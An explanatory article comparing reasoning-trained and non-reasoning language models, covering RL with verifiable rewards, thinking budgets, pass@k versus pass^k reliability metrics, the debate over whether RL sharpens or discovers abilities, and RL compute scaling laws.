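# Capability and Reliability of Reasoning-Trained Language Models Compared with Non-Reasoning Models

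## What reasoning-trained and non-reasoning models are

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one); software draws a token, appends it, and repeats. Since late 2024, developers have offered two types. A non-reasoning model starts its answer immediately. A reasoning-trained model first writes out its working, often thousands of tokens, because its developers trained it to do so with reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI announced the first well-known example, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its own, R1, four months later. A common claim is that reasoning-trained models will keep extending their lead as developers spend more on training them. Testing this claim requires comparing the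 two types, but the distinction between them is less clear than their names suggest.

### How developers make them

Both types of model begin with pretraining, in which developers feed the network an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token. DeepSeek pretrained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The result is a base model, which is awkward to use because it may continue a question with more questions. Pretraining takes most of the training time. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a model family whose data and intermediate versions are all public, reports about 47 days of base training for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and nine days for all later training.

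Developers next tune the base model to follow instructions by training it to reproduce good replies to a collection of requests (1.5 million examples for V3). Many then add preference tuning, which trains the model to favour the better of two replies to the same request.

Another training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Tulu 3* (2024) named. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models scored each reply with a reward model, a second network that imitates human preferences. *Tulu 3* replaces that network with a function that can check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether a reply obeys an instruction such as a word limit.

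*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025) gives enough detail to follow a single training step. The simplest case is R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 that skipped instruction tuning. The training software picks 32 problems and has the current model write 16 answers to each, 512 in all. The answers to a given problem differ because each token is sampled randomly. A program then checks each answer by comparing the final result with the known one or, for code, by compiling it and running it against test cases. The model is rewarded for correct answers and for putting its working between the prescribed tags, but not for the soundness of that working.

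What counts is how an answer did against the others in its group of 16. Each one receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and count 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then changes the weights to make the right answers, including their working, more probable and the wrong ones less probable. A limit on how much one update can gain from shifting an answer's probability keeps the change small, as does a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model. If all 16 answers are right, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these update steps.

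### Chain of thought and the thinking switch

A chain of thought is the working that a model writes on its way to an answer. The idea is older than reasoning training. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a look back at 2025 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, traces it to the discovery that adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt improved the output. An ordinary chat model can therefore also produce a chain of thought on request, though it gains less from doing so than a reasoning-trained model does. V3 solved 37.6% of the programming problems in the LiveCodeBench benchmark without such a request and 40.5% with one. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, points out that models like the original GPT-4 ran into sharply diminishing returns when users prompted them to reason for longer, and that reinforcement learning made long chains of thought worthwhile.

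Many newer models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns the long chain of thought on or off. With thinking on, Alibaba's Qwen3 models write their reasoning inside a marked block and then reply. With thinking off, the software inserts an empty block, and the models have learned to reply directly after it (*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, 2026). According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the team first trained for reasoning, using long worked examples and reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. It then mixed in examples without reasoning so that one set of weights could do both. The smaller Qwen3 models learned both modes by imitating the larger ones.

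A thinking budget caps the number of tokens a model may spend on its chain of thought. *S1Arena-MM* (2026) tests 21 open models that handle images and video, 13 of them with a thinking mode. Its software enforces the budget by cutting the chain off at the limit, inserting the marker that normally ends it and reading the answer immediately. The model has no information about the budget while it writes. Setting the budget to zero can also give different results from switching thinking off. Several of the models, including Google's Gemma 4, were 2.0 to 6.4 points less accurate on images and video with an empty chain of thought than in their non-thinking mode.

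Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the first widely used model to combine the two types. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes it as both an ordinary language model and a reasoning model, with a reasoning budget that programmers could set to any value up to 128,000 tokens. According to AI Central's *The Thinking Dial*, every major laboratory had a similar control a year later.

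### Two models on one base

DeepSeek's V3, a non-reasoning model, and R1, a reasoning-trained one, illustrate the difference clearly because both were trained from the same 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. To make V3, the company tuned the base to follow instructions and added a round of reinforcement learning. To make R1, it tuned the base on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems, tuned the result on a mixture of reasoning and other data, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, Guo and colleagues report 39.2% for V3 and 79.8% for R1. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow formatting instructions, V3 scores slightly higher, 86.1 to 83.3.

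Although V3 and R1 share a base model, comparing them does not fully isolate the effect of reasoning training, because V3 also received some of its benefits. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that V3's tuning data for mathematics, code and logic came from expert models trained partly on the output of an internal version of R1, and that V3's own reinforcement learning included rewards checked by rules. When DeepSeek added R1-derived data to the training of an earlier model, V2.5, its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%, and the length of its answers roughly doubled, from 769 to 1,510 tokens. Without this help, V3 would presumably have trailed R1 by more.

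The AIME comparison, however, gave R1 a higher token limit. V3's score is identical to the one in its own technical report, which limited every model to 8,192 tokens per answer, while R1 was allowed 32,768. If V3's answers were about as short as V2.5's, the lower limit had little effect on its score.

### Why a fair comparison is hard

Most published comparisons are less controlled than this one. Guo and colleagues also tested R1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o on problems from 93 mathematics competitions held in 2024, and R1 solved 61.8% to GPT-4o's 24.7%. The models had different developers and base models, and the GPT-4o version was eight months older. R1 also averaged 8,793 thinking tokens per problem, while GPT-4o's entire output averaged 711. The extra tokens alone do not seem to explain the gap. GPT-4o barely improved when the researchers took its most common answer from 16 attempts at each problem,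 which used more tokens in total than R1 did. However, this tests only one way of using extra tokens.

Comparing one model with thinking on and off removes differences in company, base model and release date, but a large difference in token use remains. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 on a composite index of benchmarks with reasoning, using 160 million tokens, and 55 without it, using 7.4 million. A thinking model's score can also vary with its token limit. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a test in which teams of models must coordinate to deal with a bomb, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with a cap of 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap.

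A subtler problem with the on/off comparison is that the model has been through reasoning training even when it answers with thinking off. The comparison therefore measures the effect of writing out a chain of thought when answering, but not the effect of the reasoning training itself, which few developers have a commercial reason to measure.

Even when reasoning and non-reasoning models are released separately, both may have had reasoning training. Ettinger and colleagues openly developed a Think and an Instruct model from the same Olmo 3 base, but that base had already seen reasoning traces late in its training, and the Instruct model also received reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) notes that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model began its tuning from a checkpoint of the Think model. With closed models, outsiders can only guess whether the non-reasoning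 version has a similar training history. Epoch AI suspected that xAI's non-reasoning Grok-3 did because it performed so well on competition mathematics.

The two types can be separated by what training taught the model to do, but not by whether it used verifiable rewards, since V3 and Olmo 3 Instruct both had them. A reasoning-trained model has learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before it answers. A non-reasoning model follows instructions and answers directly, either because it never had that training or because someone has switched off its thinking mode. Any comparison needs to specify which of these applies.

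### Measuring what a model can do and how often

Language models choose their tokens at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Three measures account for this. Pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and it suits work where a test can identify a successful attempt, such as programming. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) added pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. This measure was meant for customer service, where everyone who asks for a refund is owed the same treatment.

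Two hypothetical models repeatedly attempt the same ten tasks. Model A always solves eight of them and never solves the other two. Model B solves each task 80% of the time.

| | pass@1 | pass^5 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.9997 |

Suppose model A always solves eight of ten tasks and never solves the other two, while model B has an 80% chance of solving each task on any attempt. In five independent attempts at a task, B has a 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 probability of succeeding every time and a 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997 probability of succeeding at least once. Repeating the attempts doesn't change A's results. A leaderboard that reports only pass@1 would rank the two models equally, but B is the better choice for anyone with a good way of checking answers. Anyone who must repeatedly act on the first answer would do better with A on the eight tasks it can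 solve.

Real models are more reliable on some tasks than on others. GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in τ-bench on a single try and about 25% on all eight tries. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only about 2% of the time, so there must have been some tasks it nearly always solved and others it solved by luck. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves more generally that when success depends on something the attempts share, pass^k, the chance of succeeding on all k attempts, is at least the average success rate raised to the power k.

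The gap between pass@1 and pass@k also matters for training. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) interprets it as a sign of solutions that a model can produce but does not produce consistently. R1 has such a gap on AIME 2024, with 79.8% at the first attempt and 90.0% within 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning can improve the model in such cases because some attempts in a group succeed and others fail. On model A's two hopeless tasks, all 16 attempts would fail, so there would be no update. However, the paper warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model will do after more training.

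Consistency is the extent to which a model gives the same result when someone repeats or rewords the task. It differs from both measures. For example, Model A is perfectly consistent on the two tasks it always fails. All these figures require many runs per task, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) criticizes many studies for reporting only pass@1, too often from a single run.

### The claim and its premises

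OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) contained an early form of the claim. The company reported that o1, which had just solved 74% of an AIME exam to GPT-4o's 12%, improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking. The fuller version is that reasoning-trained models grow more capable and more consistent as developers invest more in their training, and so pull ahead of non-reasoning models. "Ahead" is a statement about a difference, so a non-reasoning model that learns from its rival's output can narrow the gap even while the rival improves. Four premises carry the claim:

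1. Training investment, meaning compute, data, task environments and research effort, keeps growing, and each increase keeps buying improvement.
2. Capability rises with that investment, so that models solve tasks they could not solve before.
3. Consistency rises with it too. A higher pass@1 is not enough for this, as model B shows.
4. The gains reach the tasks people care about. Epoch AI was doubtful here from early on, arguing that reinforcement learning works best where checking an answer is cheap, and that most economically valuable work is not like that.

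## What reasoning training changes in a model's answers

Reasoning training raises pass@1. It could do this through discovery, in which the model learns to solve problems it could not solve before, or through sharpening, in which the model becomes more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce occasionally. Sharpening alone would support the premise about consistency but leave the premise about capability in doubt.

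The two are hard to tell apart because a language model gives every token some probability, so in principle any base model can produce any finite answer, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash*. An answer can therefore be "new" only in the sense that it was too improbable to turn up in a realistic number of attempts. To test for this, researchers sample a model hundreds or thousands of times per problem, before and after reinforcement learning, and compare the share of problems it solves at least once (pass@k at large k, often called coverage). The "base model" in these experiments is whichever model the reinforcement learning started from. Some had only been pretrained, while others had already learned to follow instructions or imitate another model's reasoning.

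### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with their reasoning-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

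The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it along the way (all figures in %):

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 training steps. Over the next 300 steps, pass@1 rose by 3.2 points and pass@256 fell by 4.4 points.

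A model with hundreds of attempts can reach the right number by bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Of the 25 problems that both models had solved, the base model had at least one sound chain for 24 and the trained model for 23. The pattern also held in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Bad reasoning may still account for some correct answers in harder mathematics, however. Wu and colleagues cite work by Wen and others that counts an attempt only if its reasoning is correct too, and reinforcement learning looks better on that measure.

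Two further checks tested whether the base model could already produce the trained models' solutions. On AIME 2024, a trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems, and all 19 were among the 23 that its base model solved. The other check used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model. Under the base model, the trained model's answers were about as probable as the base model's own more typical answers. This second result comes from only two problems, so it adds little evidence.

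When a Qwen model of the same size instead learned from chains of thought written by DeepSeek's R1, its coverage rose well above the base model's at every k. The base model could evidently learn to solve more problems but lacked examples to learn from, because reinforcement learning of this kind only reinforces answers that the model itself has sampled. Yue and colleagues increased the attempts per problem from 8 to 32 during reinforcement learning, which improved coverage slightly. They left open whether much larger training runs could surpass the base model's coverage.

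### Longer training, wider coverage?

By contrast, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* (2025) that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve. According to Wu and colleagues, Liu's team holds that coverage stalls or shrinks only in specialised fields where the base model was already thoroughly trained, and that it can grow substantially elsewhere.

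In *Scaling Up RL*, much the same group (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) explain how to keep such a run going. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had already learned to reason by imitating R1, for about 16,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic and instruction following. The main danger in a long run is that the model's answers become so alike that it can no longer learn from comparing them. To prevent this, the team sampled answers with more randomness than usual and discarded problems on which the attempts all succeeded or all failed. They also penalised drift from a reference copy of the model, and replaced that copy with a recent version whenever progress stalled. Average pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles.

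Part of the gain on logic puzzles came from formatting. The base model kept putting its answers in a box instead of between the prescribed tags, so the checker rejected answers that may have been right. A model that learns only the format can appear to have learned to solve the puzzles.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had worked on *ProRL*, retested its models after converting the base model's answers into forms the checker would accept. They sampled up to 8,192 answers per mathematics problem, and twice that on some puzzles. The later of two ProRL models solved 48 questions that the base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. The large first-attempt gains were mostly on problems the base model could solve given enough attempts. On a hard graph-colouring task, training with the ProRL method raised first-attempt success from 12% to 96%, but both models solved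 every problem within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, the trained model scored 28% at the first attempt and the base model 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the trained model had reached only 30% and the base model 40%.

On three puzzles, however, the earlier ProRL model kept its lead at the largest number of attempts tried. One was BoxNet, where the model must plan a sequence of moves that brings coloured boxes to their targets. Wu and colleagues suggest that the base model could perform the individual operations but rarely combined them without a mistake. Whether learning to combine familiar steps counts as a new ability depends partly on how ability is defined, but the improvement matters to someone who needs the complete plan.

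Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, offer an explanation of why coverage shrinks. Probabilities must add up to one, so an update that makes the sampled correct answers more likely takes probability from other answers, possibly including correct ones that no attempt produced. Their proof concerns a single update to single tokens, but a whole solution can illustrate the idea. A solution with a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt has an 85% chance of being missed in 16 attempts and a 0.6% chance of being missed in 512.

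A ProRL model whose scores had levelled off after 3,000 steps was trained further with either 16 or 512 attempts per problem. Its mathematics score rose from 61.7 to 62.0 with 16 attempts and to 63.0 with 512, though the 512-attempt run was somewhat longer. The plateau was therefore partly a result of the training method. However, these are pass@1 scores, so they do not show that coverage grew.

### Both results from one experiment

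Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that coverage both rose and fell under a single training recipe. They trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Google had already tuned the Gemma model to follow instructions. In each of the 200 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 problems, so each model went through the set about twice and produced about 1.6 million answers.

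The researchers then sampled 1,024 answers to each question in six benchmarks: BoxNet, two years of AIME, MATH500 (mathematics), CodeContests (programming) and GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science). The table gives percentages before and after training.

| Model and benchmark | pass@1 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 |
| Qwen, AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 |
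| Qwen, AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen, CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 |
| Qwen, GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 |
| Qwen, BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 |
| Gemma, MATH500 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| Gemma, AIME 2024 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| Gemma, AIME 2025 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
| Gemma, CodeContests | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| Gemma, GPQA-Diamond | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
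| Gemma, BoxNet | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Pass@1 rose in nine of the twelve rows. In six of those nine, pass@1024 fell. This was the most common pattern, and the one Yue and colleagues had described.

Some changes in coverage mean very little. GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, so even random guessing would almost certainly find the right option within 1,024 attempts. Each AIME set has only 30 problems. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen model lost two problems that the base model had rarely solved, one three times and the other once in 1,024 attempts. On AIME 2025, the trained model gained two problems, solving one 24 times and the other once. The researchers' test gives p = 0.5 for each year, so chance could easily account for the difference.

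Other changes are too large for that. The team trained a second version of Qwen with 5,000 programming problems added to the mathematics. Its pass@1 on CodeContests rose to 31.6%, but it solved 228 of the 377 problems at least once, compared with 238 for the base model. One problem that only the base model solved requires a sum of differences over as many as 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, in at least one case by sorting the numbers first. The trained model never solved it because every program it wrote was too slow. On a problem about switching on lamps, the trained model produced 74 correct answers and the base model produced none.

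BoxNet provides the best evidence for discovery. After training only on mathematics, Qwen improved on both pass@1 and coverage. Gemma's pass@1 fell while its coverage nearly doubled, because it became less accurate on the 16 puzzles it could already solve and began to solve 14 others. On one puzzle with three boxes, Gemma went from 0 correct answers in 1,024 to 749. Given those 1,024 failures, its original success rate was very probably below 0.3%, which means training multiplied the rate by about 250 or more. Training may have sharpened an ability Gemma already had, but hardly any user would have seen that ability before. Formatting does not seem to explain this gain. In the pair of answers that the researchers compared, both plans were in a valid format, but the base model's plan delivered only one of the boxes.

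### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

Cheng and colleagues also examined how the solutions themselves changed. They collected 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after the mathematics training. A language model described the strategy, or "route", behind each answer, then grouped the descriptions without access to which version of Qwen had produced them. Two answers share a route if they represent the problem in the same way and rely on the same main idea, even if one contains a minor error. Another model checked the results.

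After training, the average number of routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, a drop of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.78). One programming task is to find the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. The base model used three routes in its 16 answers: eight searched a sorted list, six compared pairs one by one, and two sorted the positions by value. After training, all 16 answers searched a sorted list.

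Besides pruning routes, training led to some answers that followed a route absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These made up 487 (12.7%) of the trained model's 3,840 answers. On a question about finding two patterns near each other in a text, every base answer compared the matching positions directly, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used a faster binary search.

This is weaker evidence of discovery than it may appear. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 answers. A second batch of answers from the base model would also contain some routes missing from the first, so part of the 12.7% must come from the small sample.

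To explain how training can narrow coverage on one task and widen it on another, Cheng and colleagues divide an answer into two stages. Given a problem x, the model first chooses a strategy z and then carries it out to produce an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

A model can fail by choosing a strategy that does not work on the problem, or by choosing one that does and making a mistake. Its chance of success is the sum, over all strategies that work, of the chance of choosing the strategy times the chance of carrying it out correctly. Training can improve either the choice or the execution, and the explanation of coverage concerns the choice.

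In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, Cheng and colleagues prove that training keeps the strategies with the most support from the training problems, weighted by how closely those problems resemble the new one. It drops the rest. Among the strategies it keeps, the base model's relative preferences survive. Call the kept strategies K and the ones that work on the new problem V. The chance of choosing a working strategy after training is then

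P(K and V) ÷ P(K),

where both probabilities are the base model's. If training drops every strategy that works, the chance is zero, however good the base model was. If it mostly drops strategies that fail, a rare success can become common.

In the theory, coverage can widen or narrow even though the model never gains a new strategy. Wider coverage, as on BoxNet, therefore does not prove that a model has discovered one. But the theory cannot rule out discovery, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies from the start.

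### An example with two problems

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves the first with probability 0.30 and the second with probability 0.01, and it always succeeds once it chooses a strategy that works. On the first problem, training keeps only strategies that together had a third of the base model's probability, including the one that works, so the success rate rises to 0.30 ÷ 0.333 = 0.90. On the second problem, training drops the only strategy that works, so the success rate falls to 0.

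| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.155 | 0.45 |
| pass^5 | 0.001 | 0.30 |
| pass@8 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| pass@1024 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Each figure is an average over the two problems. For pass^5, the base model gets (0.30⁵ + 0.01⁵) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.001 and the trained model gets (0.90⁵ + 0) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.30. For pass@1024, the base model is almost certain to solve even the second problem at least once, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 0.99997. The base model's pass@k first exceeds the trained model's at k = 8.

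Someone who can check many attempts could therefore solve both problems with the model before training, but only the first afterward. The trained model is more consistent on both problems, but on the second this is only because it always fails. Yue and colleagues found a similar split on Minerva, where training increased both the number of problems that a model nearly always solved and the number that it never solved.

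The example also shows why coverage needs careful interpretation. If the success rate on the second problem had fallen from 0.01 to 0.0001 instead of to zero, the trained model would solve it within 1,024 attempts only about 10% of the time, and most tests would record it as lost. The reverse change, from 0.0001 to 0.01, would usually look like a newly solved problem. Pass@1024 is sensitive mainly to changes in success rates around one in a thousand, and it hardly changes when a success rate rises from 0.30 to 0.90.

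### What each view predicts

If reasoning training mainly concentrates probability, consistency should improve first. Pass@1 and pass^k should rise quickly on problems that the base model sometimes solves, then slow as pass@1 approaches the base model's coverage. The gap between the two can be large. In the training run by Yue and colleagues, the trained model solved 28.3% of new problems at the first attempt, while the base model solved 69.1% within 256 attempts. Further reinforcement learning could close much of that gap without discovering solutions beyond the base model's reach, but solving problems outside that coverage would take better pretraining or imitation of a stronger model. A non-reasoning model built on the same base could also partly catch up with the reasoning-trained model where extra attempts take little compute and a program can check them.

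If training discovers new solutions, coverage should keep growing as training continues, especially on problems the base model always fails. Extra attempts would then not be enough for a non-reasoning model to catch up. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* that developers should spend their computing power on pretraining if reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities, and on reinforcement learning if it discovers new ones. Their chess experiments found some of each. On easy puzzles, training reinforced moves the model already favoured, while on hard puzzles it brought out moves that had been nearly absent.

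So far the evidence favours sharpening as the main effect, since the later ProRL model lost more than three questions for each one it gained. The clearest exceptions are on tasks where the base model almost never succeeded, which is also where a new ability would be most valuable. All of these models were small by current standards, and most of the training runs were short. Cheng and colleagues trained for 200 steps, Yue and colleagues for 450 and ProRL for about 3,000, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The experiments also used self-contained questions with a single answer to check. Yue and colleagues suggest that training in which a model acts, sees the result and tries again might produce experience that the base model could not have generated alone.

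## How far returns to training investment extend

Most of the training runs in the debate over sharpening and discovery were short. A developer deciding whether to pay for a much longer run needs to predict how much it will improve the model. In pretraining, researchers do this by fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to the results of small runs and using it to predict the result of a large one. Reinforcement learning had no established equivalent until October 2025, when Khatri, Madaan and colleagues proposed one in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip).

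### An S-shaped law

The formula relates a model's pass rate to the compute that its developer has spent on reinforcement learning:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

C is the training compute, here in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the average pass@1 after that much training. R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches as compute increases. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. B sets how steep the curve is, with a larger B concentrating more of the gain near Cmid.

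For example, a model might start at a pass rate of R0 = 0.40, with A = 0.70, B = 1 and Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours. After 10,000 GPU-hours, the denominator is 2, so the model has made half of its possible gain of 0.30 and its pass rate is 0.55. After 100,000, the denominator is 1.1 and the pass rate is 0.67. After a million, the pass rate is 0.70 to two decimal places. Each percentage point gained between 10,000 and 100,000 GPU-hours takes about 7,300 GPU-hours on average, and between 100,000 and a million it takes about fifty times as many, or 370,000.

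The S shape makes sense because problems that the model always fails or always solves produce no update. Progress should therefore be slow while the model always fails most problems, fast while it sometimes solves many of them, and slow again once it reliably solves most of those it can learn to solve.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve mainly to an 8-billion-parameter model. They held back 1,000 problems at random from a set of about 53,000 mathematics problems and trained the model repeatedly on the rest, so more compute meant more passes over the same problems. Every 100 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each held-back problem, and the average pass rate became one point on the curve. The team excluded roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable.

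To test the law, the researchers fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the 8-billion-parameter model's run, then continued training to 100,000. For a larger Meta model, Llama 4 Scout, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and continued to 45,000. Both runs stayed close to their predicted curves, and three repeats of a smaller run put the uncertainty in the ceiling at about ±0.02. These forecasts are good by the standards of reinforcement learning, which is notoriously noisy. But they extended to only two to three times the GPU-hours used for fitting, and developers who plan a tenfold increase need forecasts that extend further.

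The ceiling also depends on the training method, the model and the set of problems. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. This reduced a mismatch between the software that writes the answers and the software that updates the weights, which were computing slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. Larger batches of problems and a longer output limit, about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, also raised the ceiling, although both slowed early progress. Llama 4 Scout passed the smaller model's best result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Many other adjustments mostly changed how fast a model approached its ceiling.

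A plateau may mean only that one training recipe has reached its limit. It can also be hard to predict, because some methods that performed better on small training budgets levelled off at lower performance on large ones.

The researchers measured returns on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. In runs with small batches, the pass rate on these problems kept improving after scores on other benchmarks had stalled, so a rising curve can overstate the return on training investment. R is also an average pass@1, so the law does not predict coverage or pass^k.

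### An S-curve or a straight line

Other researchers use a simpler law, in which each tenfold increase in compute adds a fixed amount:

R(C) = Rref + b × log₁₀(C ÷ Cref)

Here Rref is the pass rate at some reference amount of compute, Cref, and b is the gain per tenfold increase. The result is a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, hence the name log-linear. In the example above, a straight line with b = 0.123 matches the S-curve at three points and then parts from it:

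| RL compute (GPU-hours) | S-shaped law | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The log-linear fit cannot hold indefinitely, since at 100 million GPU-hours it would give a pass rate of 1.04, above the maximum of 1. Developers need to know how far it holds, but data from the middle of the curve cannot show this. Shen and colleagues used the log-linear form for most of their own work because their runs were too short to reveal a ceiling.

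Cheng and colleagues fitted both laws to the first 200 steps of their Qwen training runs, where the curves were often almost indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, bringing total compute to nearly twice the amount used for fitting. The runs supported different laws, even though they used the same base model and nearly the same data. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off, and the S-curve predicted its average score better.

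Predictions for mathematics stayed fairly accurate over this range, but those for coding and planning were less reliable, and individual benchmarks deviated from the curve more than the average did. This test was more relevant to buyers of AI than the one Khatri and colleagues set, and it was harder because most of the benchmarks came from outside the training collection.

Cheng and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for why the laws are similar. They treat reinforcement learning as a process that changes which strategies a language model chooses. Under that description, both formulas approximate the true course of training over a limited stretch, with an error below 1% as long as the probability of choosing a working strategy changes by no more than about 30 percentage points. The derivation assumes a single training problem and a model that has already learned to carry out its strategies.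 It explains why either curve fits well locally, but gives no reason to trust either one far outside the fitted range.

Even under the more optimistic law, constant progress requires exponentially growing compute budgets. According to Epoch AI, an early version of OpenAI's o1 scored about 25% on AIME with roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute that went into its successor, o3. Even if o3 had scored 100%, each tenfold increase in compute would have added less than 19 percentage points on average.

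### The base model sets the terms

Khatri and colleagues varied the reinforcement learning but kept the pretrained model fixed. Shen and colleagues varied both, using small chess-playing models because the experiment would be too expensive with ordinary language models.

The researchers pretrained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human chess games from the website Lichess. They encoded each move as four tokens and used no English text. They then trained the models on worked examples. To make each example, they sampled several continuations of a position from a pretrained model, merged them into a tree and wrote the tree out as a chain of thought, followed by the correct line of play. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. They compared 36 combinations of pretraining and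 reinforcement learning, using four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters, each with 8 to 11 different amounts of pretraining.

Among models given the same amount of reinforcement learning, those with lower pretraining loss (a measure of error in predicting the next token) tended to solve more puzzles on the first attempt. The rank correlation between pretraining loss and this first-attempt success rate, pass@1, strengthened from −0.93 with the least reinforcement learning to −0.99 with the most. Pretraining loss also predicted pass@1 better after reinforcement learning than before it, so the training seems to have brought out differences between the pretrained models that had been partly hidden.

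More pretraining also made reinforcement learning more productive. The gain per tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute rose with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens (correlation 0.84), and model size had a weaker effect. For the 20-million-parameter model, the only one whose runs could be fitted with an S-curve, the curve's ceiling also tracked pretraining loss. A developer whose reinforcement learning has stopped producing gains may therefore be able to get more by pretraining a better base model.

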